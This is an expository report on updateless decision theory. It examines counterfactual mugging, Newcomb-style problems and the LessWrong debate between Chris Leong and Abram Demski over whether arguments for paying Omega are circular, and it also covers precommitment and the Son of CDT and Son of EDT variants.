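# Justifying updateless decision theory without begging the question

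## Counterfactual mugging and the two ways of evaluating a choice

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it learned what it now knows, even when, given what it now knows, doing so is a pure loss. Wei Dai published the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later discussion also took place.

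Decision theory studies what an agent should do, given its beliefs and preferences. It usually represents beliefs as probabilities and preferences as numbers called utilities. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theories, these are the agent's current probabilities, after it has taken in all its evidence. Choosing this way is *updateful*. An *updateless* agent calculates the average from an earlier set of beliefs and sticks with the result whatever it has since observed. Updateful choice seems like common sense to most people, so defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT) need to argue for their view. The usual objection is that their arguments assume what they should prove.

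### The case

Most of the dispute is about one thought experiment, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, even in situations that never arise. It comes to you and says that it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have paid you $10,000, provided that you are someone who would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

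Nesov sets up the problem so that you can either keep your $100 or give it up for nothing. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to bind yourself. With advance notice, he remarks, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. An agent that first learns of the decision after the coin has landed is *born into the problem*. Omega will never come back, so you have no reputation to build. Nesov also stipulates that the coin falls the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds physics, which rules out the thought that a copy of you in another branch is collecting the money.

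Writers differ on which side of the coin makes Omega ask for money. Dai uses heads, as does *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which also reduces the sums to $10 and $100. The rest of this report follows Nesov's convention, in which Omega asks you for $100 on tails and may pay you $10,000 on heads.

### Two sums

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. Here the agent has a decision to make only when Omega asks for money, so there are two policies to compare.

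| Policy | Outcome on tails | Outcome on heads | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The fourth column gives the *ex ante value*, the expected value under the beliefs held before the observation, which are called the *prior*. For paying, this is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The last column gives the *ex interim value*, the expected value under the beliefs held after the observation, when it is time to act. The probability of heads is then zero, so the $10,000 no longer contributes to the expected value.

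Both parties accept every number in this table but disagree about which of the last two columns the agent should use to decide whether to pay the $100.

Omega need not be a perfect predictor for the first sum to favour paying. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, the expected value before the toss is 5,000q − 50 dollars for paying and 5,000(1 − q) dollars for refusing, so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5 per cent. Like Dai's own calculation, this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to you whether you are winning or losing.

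It also needs an earlier standpoint from which to average, which is a more substantial assumption than it seems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the ex ante perspective as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point, which may be purely hypothetical. For an agent born into the problem, that point must be hypothetical, because nobody who knew the rules was there before the toss to judge that paying was worth $4,950.

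The problem in counterfactual mugging can arise without an infallible predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it to the other player. She loses more the more strongly he suspects a high card. Suppose, for illustration, that she loses $1 if he is certain the card is high, 25 cents if he thinks the odds are even, and nothing if he is certain it is low. When Alice holds a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, the other player can tell that a hidden card is high just by knowing how she plays. She then loses an average of 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. Hiding a low card therefore loses her money on that draw and benefits her only on draws where the card is high.

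### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

The two updateful theories that dominate the literature disagree about an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

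An agent following *causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. The contents of the box are already settled, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is inside, and the CDT agent takes both. An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, and the EDT agent takes one.

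MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the two rules into formulas that differ by a single symbol. Write A for the act, O for the observation and U for utility. On observing o:

- An EDT agent chooses the act a that maximises E[U | A = a, O = o].
- A CDT agent chooses the act a that maximises E[U | do(A = a), O = o].

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the act from outside and cuts its link to whatever in the agent's past would have produced it, including the character the predictor relied on.

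Both formulas condition on the observation, "O = o", which in counterfactual mugging is that the coin fell tails. Given tails, paying neither causes nor indicates any gain, so the EDT and CDT agents both keep their $100.

Dai's alternative drops that term. UDT now comes in two versions, which Demski and colleagues write roughly as follows, with π for the agent's policy and the expectation always taken by the prior:

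- UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the act a that maximises E[U | π(o) = a].
- UDT 1.1: choose the policy π that maximises E[U | π], then do whatever π assigns to o.

A UDT agent of either version pays Omega. The agent is disposed to pay if asked, whichever way the coin falls. This disposition costs it $100 on tails and earns it $10,000 on heads.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can give different answers when an agent has to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin fallen the other way. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one response at a time. If its prior gives more than a two-thirds chance that its other response is "$10", whatever it says now, then $10 is the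 better answer, and it can get stuck there. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and says $20, because "$20 either way" is the best policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the difference in procedure: a UDT 1.1 agent calculates the best policy without using any input, and uses the input only to look up the answer. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has only one response to choose, so the two versions agree.

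An updateless agent still uses evidence. Its policy can prescribe an umbrella when it rains. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts draws from an urn of five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score is to quote the share of red among the balls left, which is the same figure that ordinary updating gives. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, say that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. The exceptions arise when something in the world, such as Omega's payment, depends on what the agent would do after an observation it may never make.

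### Why updatelessness takes two changes

MacDermott and colleagues argue that moving from CDT or EDT to an updateless theory requires both choosing policies instead of acts and not updating. Counterfactual mugging shows why neither is enough alone.

Suppose the agent compares policies but still conditions on its observation. Given that the coin fell tails, "pay when asked" yields −$100 and "refuse when asked" yields $0. These values are the same as before because the policy's payoff on heads gets no weight.

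Now suppose it drops the observation but goes on comparing acts. For the causal agent, intervening on the act leaves Omega's prediction where it was, since the prediction tracks the agent's rule and not the physical handing over of money. Paying then costs $100 half the time and gains nothing. The evidential agent has an odder problem: it can only hand over the money if Omega asks, and Omega asks only on tails, so "I pay" carries the news that the coin fell tails. The observation that the agent had left out comes back in through the act. (UDT 1.0 escapes this, although it deals with one response at a time, because it conditions on π(o) = a, the response the agent *would* give.)

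Whether to update is a separate question from whether to use causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT). MacDermott and colleagues list updateful and updateless versions of each and compare them in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if it expects you to take only that box when you see it full. Updateful CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, while the updateless versions take only the second. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the expected payoff is about $11,000 for updateful agents and $990,010 for updateless ones.

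### Who gets the money

That last result is a weaker argument for updatelessness in general than it appears to be. Abram Demski explains why in *Two Types of Updatelessness*.

He observes that in some problems, the agent who reasons updatelessly is also the one who gains from it. He calls this *all-upside* updatelessness. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go instead to a possible self that the agent who pays no longer believes exists. This is *mixed-upside* updatelessness.

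Newcomb's problem fits the first description, and so does Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is an excellent judge of character will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 once they arrive. Once she is safe in town, paying would gain her nothing, so an updateful traveller would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats this as the same problem as Newcomb's with transparent boxes. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the full box.

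At the moment of choice, the hitchhiker and the mugging victim each lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. But if the driver never errs, every traveller who reaches town is someone who pays, and she is alive because of it. In the mugging, people who refuse also face the choice after tails, and they end up $100 better off than those who pay. When a reader made much the same point under Demski's post, he agreed, and added that a commitment in the all-upside cases rules out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while in the mixed cases it is a gamble.

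This is why counterfactual mugging raises the dispute about circularity and the hitchhiker does not. A sceptic who counts only what really happens to people can still find that hitchhikers who pay do better than those who would not. Both sides can see this result, though they disagree about what to conclude from it. Some will say that the driver rewards irrationality, as causal decision theorists say of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. In counterfactual mugging, among people whose coin fell tails, everyone who refuses does better than everyone who pays. The payers come out ahead only if we also count the people whose coin fell heads, and the dispute is about whether someone whose coin fell tails should give those people any weight.

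Demski himself calls the claim of higher expected value in the mixed cases "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on one's prior. If an agent's prior probability of heads is below 1/101, refusing has the higher expected value by that prior. This dependence hardly matters when everyone agrees that the coin is fair, but it matters a good deal when the "coin" is a digit of pi. He also points out that one can build decision theories that handle only the all-upside cases. Being persuaded by the hitchhiker case therefore does not yet give someone a reason to pay Omega.

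### Begging the question

An argument begs the question when it assumes what it is meant to prove. In the crude form, a premise restates the conclusion in different words. More often, the premise is formally a separate claim, but only someone who already believed the conclusion would have a reason to believe it. Such an argument can be valid and have a true conclusion, but it cannot change anyone's mind.

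An argument can use a premise that the opponent rejects without begging the question. Someone who thinks you should refuse to pay Omega must reject at least one premise of any valid argument for paying, or contradict himself. If his rejection were enough to make the argument circular, no valid argument could count against anyone's view. Whether the argument is circular depends on whether the premise has some support that he could weigh before making up his mind about Omega.

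Suppose someone argues that you should pay because paying has the higher ex ante value, and a rational agent goes by ex ante value. The second premise *is* the updateless rule. The refuser has already agreed to the $4,950 and learns nothing from hearing it again. But "you should refuse, because paying only loses you money" is no better, since it loses you money only by the ex interim sum, and the payer has agreed to that one too. (Chris Leong and Demski have argued over which side this embarrasses more.)

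This fault can be hard to spot in a general claim. Soares and Fallenstein write that wherever the two methods differ, agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on what they observe. Their example is blackmail, where an agent known to refuse never receives the threat, and the claim is hard to dispute there. In counterfactual mugging, the claim is true on average over both sides of the coin but false among agents who saw tails, so using "outperform" without qualification assumes that the average is the right way to evaluate the choice.

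An argument for paying could instead start from the premise that something has gone wrong with an agent who makes a plan, learns nothing it had not allowed for, and then drops the plan when the time comes. A refuser may well reject this premise, but people find it plausible on ordinary grounds, such as the case of someone who sets an alarm with conviction at night and silences it in the morning, which the wiki entry uses to illustrate conflicting desires over time. The argument may still fail, because the sleeper's desires have changed, while the mugging victim has only learned how a coin landed. In that case the analogy would be at fault, and the refuser can examine the analogy without first deciding whether to pay.

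## The charge of circularity against each side

Chris Leong asked "Counterfactual Mugging: Why should you pay?" on LessWrong on 17 December 2019 (GreaterWrong, 2019). Abram Demski wrote the longest answer, and the two argued at length beneath it. Both think you should pay Omega, so they spend almost the whole exchange on what would count as a justification. They disagree about whether the usual reasons for paying are any good, and each accuses the other of assuming what he needs to prove.

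### The answers Leong had already rejected

Leong expected most people to say you should pay, because an even chance of $10,000 is an excellent return on $100. He leaned that way himself but thought paying was harder to justify than it looks, since someone who refuses can admit this and still hold that it has no bearing on what to do after tails.

A common answer is that you would have committed to paying if you had heard of the game in time. Leong grants this, but you did not hear of it in time, and he thinks those who defend paying must explain why you should act as though you had. He contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where you would like to be someone who had committed to taking one box all along, and if you take one box, you find out that you are. After tails in the mugging, you would like to be someone who had never committed to paying, and if you keep your $100, you find out that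 you are.

Leong has a similar complaint about the slogan that rational agents should win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had used it to defend taking one box, arguing that if your usual way of reasoning costs you the million, you should stop reasoning that way. Leong points out that someone who refuses to pay can use the same slogan to defend keeping the $100.

Leong also considers hedging, and says you should pay even if you think there is only a 1-in-50 chance that your case for refusing is mistaken. He does not show his working, but the figure fits a calculation that weights the value each side assigns to paying by the chance that side is right. If p is your probability that the payer's way of evaluating the choice is right, paying is worth 4,950p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive when p is above about 1.98 per cent. At 1 in 50, paying comes out ahead by one dollar.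 Leong thinks this is fine advice for someone who actually meets Omega, but it does not answer his question of which way of evaluating the choice is right.

Another forum contributor, cousin_it, prefers to ask which decision theory we would program into an AI that others might copy or inspect. Leong calls this a good point but notes that someone could have set up a counterfactual mugging before anyone built the AI, in which case the AI too would already be in the problem when it came into existence.

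### What the average includes

During the exchange, Leong gave a version with higher stakes. Suppose Omega wants to cut off your hand. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have saved your life, provided you were someone who would give up the hand. Why should a commitment you never made matter now?

Demski answered with a comparable case, in which someone is willing to risk great harm to save your life because he trusts you to do the same for him. You can now save him from a fatal injury by sacrificing your hand. Demski thinks you can see this as a good deal even without an earlier agreement, since it could have been your life at stake. He said that insisting you are in the world where only your hand is at risk begs the question in favour of updateful reasoning, especially when updateless reasoning does better on average.

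Leong replied that the comparison would not move someone who is selfish about worlds that did not happen. He then set out his charge of circularity in three steps:

1. The payer wants to show that we should take counterfactual outcomes into account when we decide.
2. He argues that deciding in this way does better on average.
3. The average already includes the counterfactual outcomes whose value is in dispute.

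So the average can give you a reason to count what would have happened on heads only if you already have an independent reason to count it.

Leong's wording of the charge is slightly off. He says that the second step depends on the first, but anyone can calculate the $4,950, including a refuser who gives heads no weight. The circularity comes in the inference from "this does better on average" to "you should do it", which takes the updateless rule as a premise. Leong is right that a payer with no other support for that rule has begged the question.

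Data would not help such a payer. When another reader told Leong just to ask which algorithm wins, he replied that an experimenter would first have to decide whether to score everyone who faces the coin or only those who see tails. Once that is decided, Leong says, there is no need to run the experiment. Suppose that 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each meet Omega once, and the coin falls evenly in both groups. The payers gain $4,950,000 overall, while the refusers gain nothing. But among those who see tails, the 500 payers lose $50,000 in total and the 500 refusers lose nothing.

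### Judging a rule by its own standard

Demski did not accept that the average was the problem. He asked why it matters that we know we are not in the heads world. It matters only if what we know now determines which worlds we should count, which is the updateful rule. In his view, Leong had rejected the payer's argument by relying on the refuser's conclusion.

Demski had already made a more general point in his first answer. Suppose an EDT agent asks how it should act in future situations, and measures success by the expected value calculated once each situation arises. It is bound to conclude that it should follow EDT, because that expected value is what EDT tells it to maximise. Demski calls this reasoning circular and says that a variant of it would justify any decision procedure.

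He is right about that, and a silly rule makes it easy to see. Imagine someone who always takes the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. He judges decision rules by how early in the alphabet their choices fall, and his own rule gets a perfect score. (He would also pay Omega, since "hand over" comes before "keep".)

The charge of circularity also applies to updateless decision theory. UDT 1.1 selects the policy with the highest ex ante value, so no policy can beat its choice when policies are scored by ex ante value. A payer who offers this as evidence for UDT is arguing in a circle, because the scoring rule already assumes the standard that UDT uses.

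Demski answers the charge by having the agent use its present standard to choose a rule for the future. Consider an updateful agent that has not yet met Omega. It assigns a probability of one half to heads in some future mugging, so by its present standard a rule of paying is worth $4,950 per mugging and a rule of refusing is worth nothing. It therefore prefers that its future self pay. Yet if it is still reasoning updatefully when Omega asks for the money, it will refuse. An updateless agent that does the same calculation finds no such conflict, because it plans to pay and then pays.

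This is a real difference between the two, and Demski derives it without assuming that updateless reasoning is correct. An updateful agent can do the whole calculation with its current beliefs, giving no weight to any world it knows is not its own.

Leong asked why someone could not use the same argument to defend CDT in Newcomb's problem. Demski answered that CDT does worse there from his present perspective. A causal agent can check this claim, so it does not rest only on Demski's opinion. Before the predictor has examined it, the agent can cause the million to be there by becoming the sort of agent that takes one box, so it would choose to make that change. The method can therefore lead an agent to give up the theory it started with, which the alphabet method could never do.

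Demski goes further and says that a CDT or EDT agent that reasons this way will arrive at UDT. It may instead arrive at "Son of CDT" or "Son of EDT". These are the rules that CDT and EDT agents would adopt if they could bind their future choices now, and they may disagree with UDT about a coin that has already landed.

### Thinking ahead

When Leong laid out his three steps, Demski replied that this was not his argument. Demski's argument starts from the position people are in when they do decision theory. He and Leong are working out how to reason about such cases, and nobody has asked either of them for $100. From that position, heads and tails are equally likely and paying is the best strategy. Demski says the purpose of this work is to guide later choices, so we should judge a decision rule by how well it does from the standpoint of someone choosing a rule in advance.

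He claims that this avoids circularity because it rests on a fact about the world, namely why people do decision theory. He adds that if people generally did it to settle the choice already in front of them, Leong's argument would make sense and his would not.

Demski supports the view with an example about shopping. You may plan to go to the grocery store and change your mind when you learn that it is closed. But it would be odd to plan to go *even if* it is closed, and then turn back on learning just that. He thinks an updateful agent in the mugging does the same kind of thing. It wants its future self to hand over the money if asked, and when Omega asks, it decides not to. If preferences stay fixed, Demski says, beliefs about what to do given certain information should stay fixed as well, apart from errors that come from limited powers of reasoning. (That exception is larger than it looks.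 In a caveat to his answer, he says that many parts of his argument collapse for agents with such limits, and that he has become pessimistic about UDT-like ideas, although he still thinks you should pay.)

Leong objected that the claim about the purpose of decision theory was an attempt at proof by definition. He also said that we can just as well imagine a mugging happening now, to someone who had no time to commit to anything.

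The first objection is a fair response to some of what Demski says. In one reply, he describes decision theory as thinking we do ahead of time to help us make decisions. Even if we accept that definition, we still have to decide what to do when Omega is standing in front of us, and the definition doesn't make that any easier. Similarly, doctors write treatment protocols in advance and judge them by how well they work across all future patients. A doctor who has a particular patient's test results can still ask whether to follow the protocol, and telling her that protocols are for planning ahead doesn't answer her question.

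Demski had expected this kind of objection. He wrote that if there is some other subject called "the right decision theory", he would be curious to know what it is. He added that highly capable agents would pay, because they would rewrite themselves to act as they would have committed to act. Leong's question about the person in front of Omega seems a good candidate for the other subject. The remark about capable agents, like the rest of the argument, applies only to an agent that had the chance to rewrite itself before learning how the coin fell.

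One can accept nearly everything Demski says about planning and still leave the later choice to an updateful theory. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* shows how this might work. In its main example, a predictor threatens to release embarrassing information unless you pay $100. He loses something by making the threat, so he makes it only if he expects you to pay. You do better if you commit to refusing before he decides, and the paper proposes a "generalized precommitment" to cover situations of this kind. An updateful reasoner can welcome this commitment as useful today without changing his view of which act is best for someone who never made it.

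Leong's second objection is stronger, and Demski largely concedes it. According to LessWrong's entry on the case, people generally agree that you should commit to paying in advance if you can, and they dispute only what to do if you did not. Leong agrees about advance commitment, saying repeatedly that future muggings are not a difficult problem and that he wants to know about the mugging in front of you. Demski says that his notion of winning favours paying "except for some finite set of counterfactual muggings which we already know about". Nesov's victim first hears of the game when Omega tells him that the coin fell tails, so he knows about that mugging from the start and it falls within Demski's exception.

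Demski is surprisingly relaxed about the exception. He says that how an agent deals with a single mugging is "kind of its own business", as long as it does not go on refusing forever. He doubts that the pure one-off case tells us much, because an agent that has had no chance to learn cannot be expected to reason in any particular way. He had already argued in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) that every game is in a sense a repeated one. These doubts concern which earlier beliefs an agent could have had, and they do not show that the person in front of Omega should hand over the money.

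So the argument from thinking ahead is not circular, but it does not cover the case Leong asked about. How much it leaves out depends on how many agents are truly born into the problem. Leong observes that even if Omega set up the game before you existed, you might have time to commit to paying in all such cases before you learned of this one. Anyone who has read about counterfactual mugging has had that opportunity. Whether someone who made that commitment has a reason to keep it after seeing tails is a separate question about plans in general.

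### Who has to prove what

Demski also replied to the charge of circularity by saying the problem's description requires that the coin could have fallen heads, so we cannot consider tails in isolation. Doing so would make it a different problem, in which Omega asks for $100 out of the blue.

A refuser can agree that the two stories differ and still say that they call for the same act, since in both, handing over the money costs $100 and gains nothing. The difference gives you a reason to pay only if what would have happened on heads matters, so here Demski does assume the point at issue. Leong answered that the problem requires only a counterfactual possibility, and that because such a possibility is by definition not actual, its relevance is unclear.

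Someone could use Leong's answer to argue that you should refuse to pay, because heads did not happen and what did not happen has no bearing on what you should do. Everyone accepts that heads did not happen, but the second claim is the updateful rule, so the argument would be as circular as the payer's bare appeal to the average. Leong himself thinks you should pay. He is telling Demski that he has not yet heard a good reason to, and asking for a reason does not beg the question.

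He needs a reason to treat refusal as the position that others have to overturn. He takes considering only the world you are in as the default, because he thinks an average person is likely to start there. He was looking for an argument strong enough to displace that default, and he "freely" admits that he has given no first-principles argument for the default itself.

Demski was not sure that the average person starts from updateful reasoning, because he thought such a person would have ideas about duty, honour and consistency that serve some of the same purposes as updatelessness. He allowed that updateful reasoning is a natural starting point for someone with a background in modern economics or Bayesian decision theory. Leong replied that only people who reason updatefully by default need convincing, and that he had been one of them until recently.

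That reply identifies who needs to be persuaded, but it does not show that they are right. If a survey found that most people would pay Omega, the refusers would have to do the persuading, but the case for each side would be no stronger or weaker. It is sensible to require anyone who wants to change a person's mind to offer that person a reason, whether a payer is trying to persuade an updateful reasoner or a refuser is trying to persuade payers.

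### Four tests for a non-circular argument

Neither Leong nor Demski draws up a list of conditions that a good argument for paying should meet, but their exchange suggests one. The following four tests are this report's own, and later sections use them to judge each argument:

1. An updateful reasoner could accept the premises before making up his mind about Omega.
2. The conclusion covers a mugging that the agent is born into.
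3. The same form of argument would not justify any rule whatever.
4. The argument does not work by altering the agent's preferences or the facts of the case.

To pass the test, a premise must be one that an updateful reasoner *could* accept, even if he rejects it once he sees where it leads. There must be a reason to accept it that does not depend on already favouring ex ante value. The bare appeal to the average does not meet this condition. Demski's remark about the grocery store does, since people can find the shopper's behaviour odd without a view about Omega, though they may still decide that the mugging is different.

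Demski's case for thinking ahead may be sound even though it does not cover muggings that an agent is born into. It gives an updateful agent a good reason to become someone who will pay in future muggings, and it is hard to see how a refuser could object to that. But this conclusion is about preparation, and it does not show that Nesov's victim should pay.

The test of whether an argument could justify any rule comes from Demski's complaint about EDT agents that approve of EDT. The hedging argument also fails this test. Suppose a man claims that giving $100 to the next stranger in a green hat is worth $1 million, in some sense that you have failed to understand. If you allow a 1-in-5,000 chance that he is right, the expected gain is about $100 after subtracting the money you hand over, so the hedging argument implies that you should give the stranger the money. If he names a large enough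 sum, the same calculation will recommend almost anything that you think has some chance of being right. This may be a problem for hedging in general, but it means that hedging gives no particular support to updateless choice.

The last test is whether an argument for paying leaves the original problem unchanged. Leong asks why someone might not simply fail to care about the selves he would have been had the coin landed heads. If you do care about them enough, paying can be right even on an updateful theory, because their good fortune is part of what you value now. Something similar may be true of Demski's comparison with the man who would have risked his life for you. It involves a real person to save and perhaps a debt to honour, and either could move someone who gives no weight to outcomes he knows did not happen. Likewise, if Omega will return tomorrow with another coin and remember how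 you behaved, paying may be a good investment by updateful standards. Such arguments can give people real reasons to pay, but they do so by changing the problem to one in which updateful and updateless agents agree.

None of these tests measures how strong an argument is, and an argument that isn't circular can still be too weak to justify the sacrifice it recommends. Leong grants that it counts against a decision procedure if its followers would commit to one act in advance and then prefer another when the time comes. He adds that this might persuade someone to give up $100 but perhaps not to accept being tortured.

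Leong believes he has found an argument that does better than Demski's. It uses a symmetrical variant of the mugging, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which he thinks the updateful perspective fails by its own standards.

### The same demand on an argument for refusing

A refuser who wants to change a payer's mind has to meet matching conditions. His premises must be ones that an updateless reasoner could accept before deciding whether to pay Omega, which rules out "paying only loses you money". His conclusion must cover counterfactual mugging itself, not just cases involving umbrellas and urns, where an updateless agent acts the same way as one who updates. He may not score decision rules by their value in the situation the agent faces and then conclude that updateful rules do best. He must also keep the case as stated, because a payer could agree to refuse if Omega might be lying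 or if you could not spare the $100.

The refuser might begin with sunk costs. Someone who stays to the end of a dull film because he paid for the ticket is making a mistake. The money is gone whether he stays or leaves, so he should think only about the rest of his evening. A payer can agree without conceding anything. The refuser could then generalize from such cases to the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, which decision theorists call *separability*. If that principle holds without exception, what Omega would have paid on heads is as irrelevant as the price of the ticket. The payer can reply that the cinema did not set the ticket price by predicting whether the customer would walk out. The refuser then has to explain why a principle that seems right about films should also hold when a payment depends on how you would choose.

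## Committing before the coin is tossed

Leong and Demski agree that someone who hears of the game before the coin is tossed should commit to paying. Someone who would refuse to pay without such a commitment can agree without changing their position, because the case for committing uses only updateful premises.

Suppose you expect Omega to play the game with you later this week. Omega has not yet examined you or tossed the coin, and you have a reliable way to bind yourself to pay if asked. A CDT agent in your place would bind itself, because doing so causes Omega to predict that it will pay. If it stayed free, it would refuse after tails and Omega would foresee this, so binding itself is worth the full $4,950. An EDT agent reaches the same figure because binding itself is strong evidence that Omega will predict payment.

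The $4,950 is the agent's gain per expected toss. Omega asks for money only on tails, so an agent that expects one request expects about two tosses and gains $9,900 by binding itself. Even an agent that sees only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single toss should bind itself if doing so costs less than $4.95.

These figures apply only if you are certain to keep the commitment. If there is a 60 per cent chance that you would pay, and Omega foresees whether you would, the commitment is worth 60 per cent of $4,950, or $2,970.

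### A commitment for unforeseen problems

An agent cannot make a separate commitment for every problem it might meet, because it does not know what they all are. Julian Stastny, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a way around this in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*. The agent makes a "meta-commitment" to act in any later problem as it would have wanted to commit to acting, had it known of that problem when it made the meta-commitment. An agent that starts with decision theory X and makes this meta-commitment becomes "Son of X".

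The agent uses X to evaluate becoming Son of X, as it would any other act. At its earliest opportunity, it commits to whatever policy is best by its beliefs at that moment, so the policy depends on those beliefs and on how X evaluates choices.

An agent's beliefs about mathematics matter too. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is even. An agent that has not worked out the digit can treat odd and even as equally likely, and bind itself to pay. It will then pay even if it has computed the digit by the time Omega asks. An agent that already knows the digit is even would not make the same commitment, because it would gain nothing from it.

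### One agent and three muggings

Suppose an agent makes the general commitment at noon on Wednesday. Omega plays three games with it that week, each with its own coin, and all three coins land tails.

In two of the games, Omega asks for the money on Friday, and at noon on Wednesday the agent has no information about how either coin lands. These games differ in that Omega makes its prediction on Thursday in one and made it on Tuesday in the other. In the third game, Omega made its prediction on Tuesday, then told the agent on Wednesday morning that the coin had landed tails and gave it until that evening to answer.

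At noon on Wednesday, the agent calculates how much better or worse it is to pay than to refuse. The table shows the result and what the agent then does. It assumes a perfect predictor.

| Omega predicts | Omega asks | Paying compared with refusing, by CDT | Paying compared with refusing, by EDT | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Friday | +$4,950 | +$4,950 | Pays | Pays |
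| Tuesday | Friday | −$50 | +$4,950 | Refuses | Pays |
| Tuesday | Wednesday morning | −$100 | −$100 | Refuses | Refuses |

When Omega predicts on Thursday, the commitment comes before the prediction and helps to cause it. The commitment is also evidence of what Omega will predict. Each agent has the same reason to commit as in the simple case, and both pay on Friday.

The two agents act differently if Omega made its prediction on Tuesday and asks for payment on Friday. At noon on Wednesday, the CDT agent has to treat the prediction as settled, so nothing it does can change r, the probability that Omega predicted payment. Binding itself to pay is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars, and binding itself to refuse is worth 5,000r dollars, so refusing is better by $50 whatever r is. The CDT agent therefore leaves cases where Omega predicted before noon out of its commitment to pay.

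For the EDT agent, the probability r of a favourable prediction is 1 if it binds itself to pay, because a perfect predictor will have foreseen that on Tuesday, and 0 if it binds itself to refuse. Paying is then worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. Paying would still be better with a much less accurate predictor, as long as r were more than one percentage point higher for paying than for refusing. Stastny uses a case of this kind to distinguish Son of CDT from Son of EDT. He says that going updateless cannot have caused an earlier prediction but can be evidence of what it was.

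Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, describes the same split in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent writes the code for a new agent that it expects to face the two boxes. If Omega examines the new agent before filling the boxes, the new agent takes one box. If Omega examined only the original CDT agent and predicted the new agent's choice from that, the new agent takes both, even though Omega's prediction could be equally accurate in either case. Any agents that the new agent creates will also use the moment when the CDT agent first wrote the code as the dividing line.

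The date of a commitment therefore becomes strangely important. Suppose a second CDT agent is just like the first but committed itself on Monday. Omega examines both on Tuesday and asks both for $100 on Friday. The one that committed on Monday pays, and the one that committed on Wednesday refuses. A CDT agent can defend the difference, because on Monday it could still influence Omega's prediction and on Wednesday it could not. But this reasoning does not lead it to UDT, although Demski suggested it would get there. A UDT agent whose prior dates from before the three tosses pays in all three games. Arbital places Son of CDT "somewhere in the middle", between CDT and UDT.

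Son of EDT is closer to UDT, but an agent following it still refuses the request Omega made on Wednesday morning. By noon, the agent knows that this coin landed tails. Paying would lose it $100 without causing or being evidence of any gain, so neither CDT nor EDT gives the agent a reason to include this request in its commitment.

As worded, the meta-commitment doesn't require the agent to pay. The agent promises to do what it would have wanted to commit to if it had known of the problem at noon, but it did know of the problem at noon, including how the coin had landed. It could instead promise to do what it would have wanted to commit to on Monday. That promise would require it to pay, but given what the agent believes at noon, the promise's only effect in this game would be to lose the agent $100.

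### Agents born into the problem

The victim in Nesov's mugging is in the same position as this agent on Wednesday morning. If he becomes Son of CDT or Son of EDT only after Omega asks him for money, he will have a good rule for later muggings but still no reason to pay in this one. Stastny makes the same point about anyone Omega approaches before they make this change.

He treats this as a serious limit because he is asking what could lead someone who is not already a UDT agent to act like one. He counts himself among such people and wants "non-tautological grounds" for any updateless choice he makes. In his view, an updateless choice that departs from the updateful one is, at least roughly by definition, a bad choice by one's current lights. Telling him that updateless agents pay, or that he would have wanted to commit to paying, would therefore be no use, because he needs a reason he can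 recognise without already being a UDT agent.

Stastny distinguishes four motivations that might supply one:

- The agent makes a general commitment in advance.
- The agent cares for its own sake about what happens in worlds other than the one it observes.
- The agent suspects that it may be in a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction.
- The agent rejects all the rival decision theories and adopts UDT as what remains.

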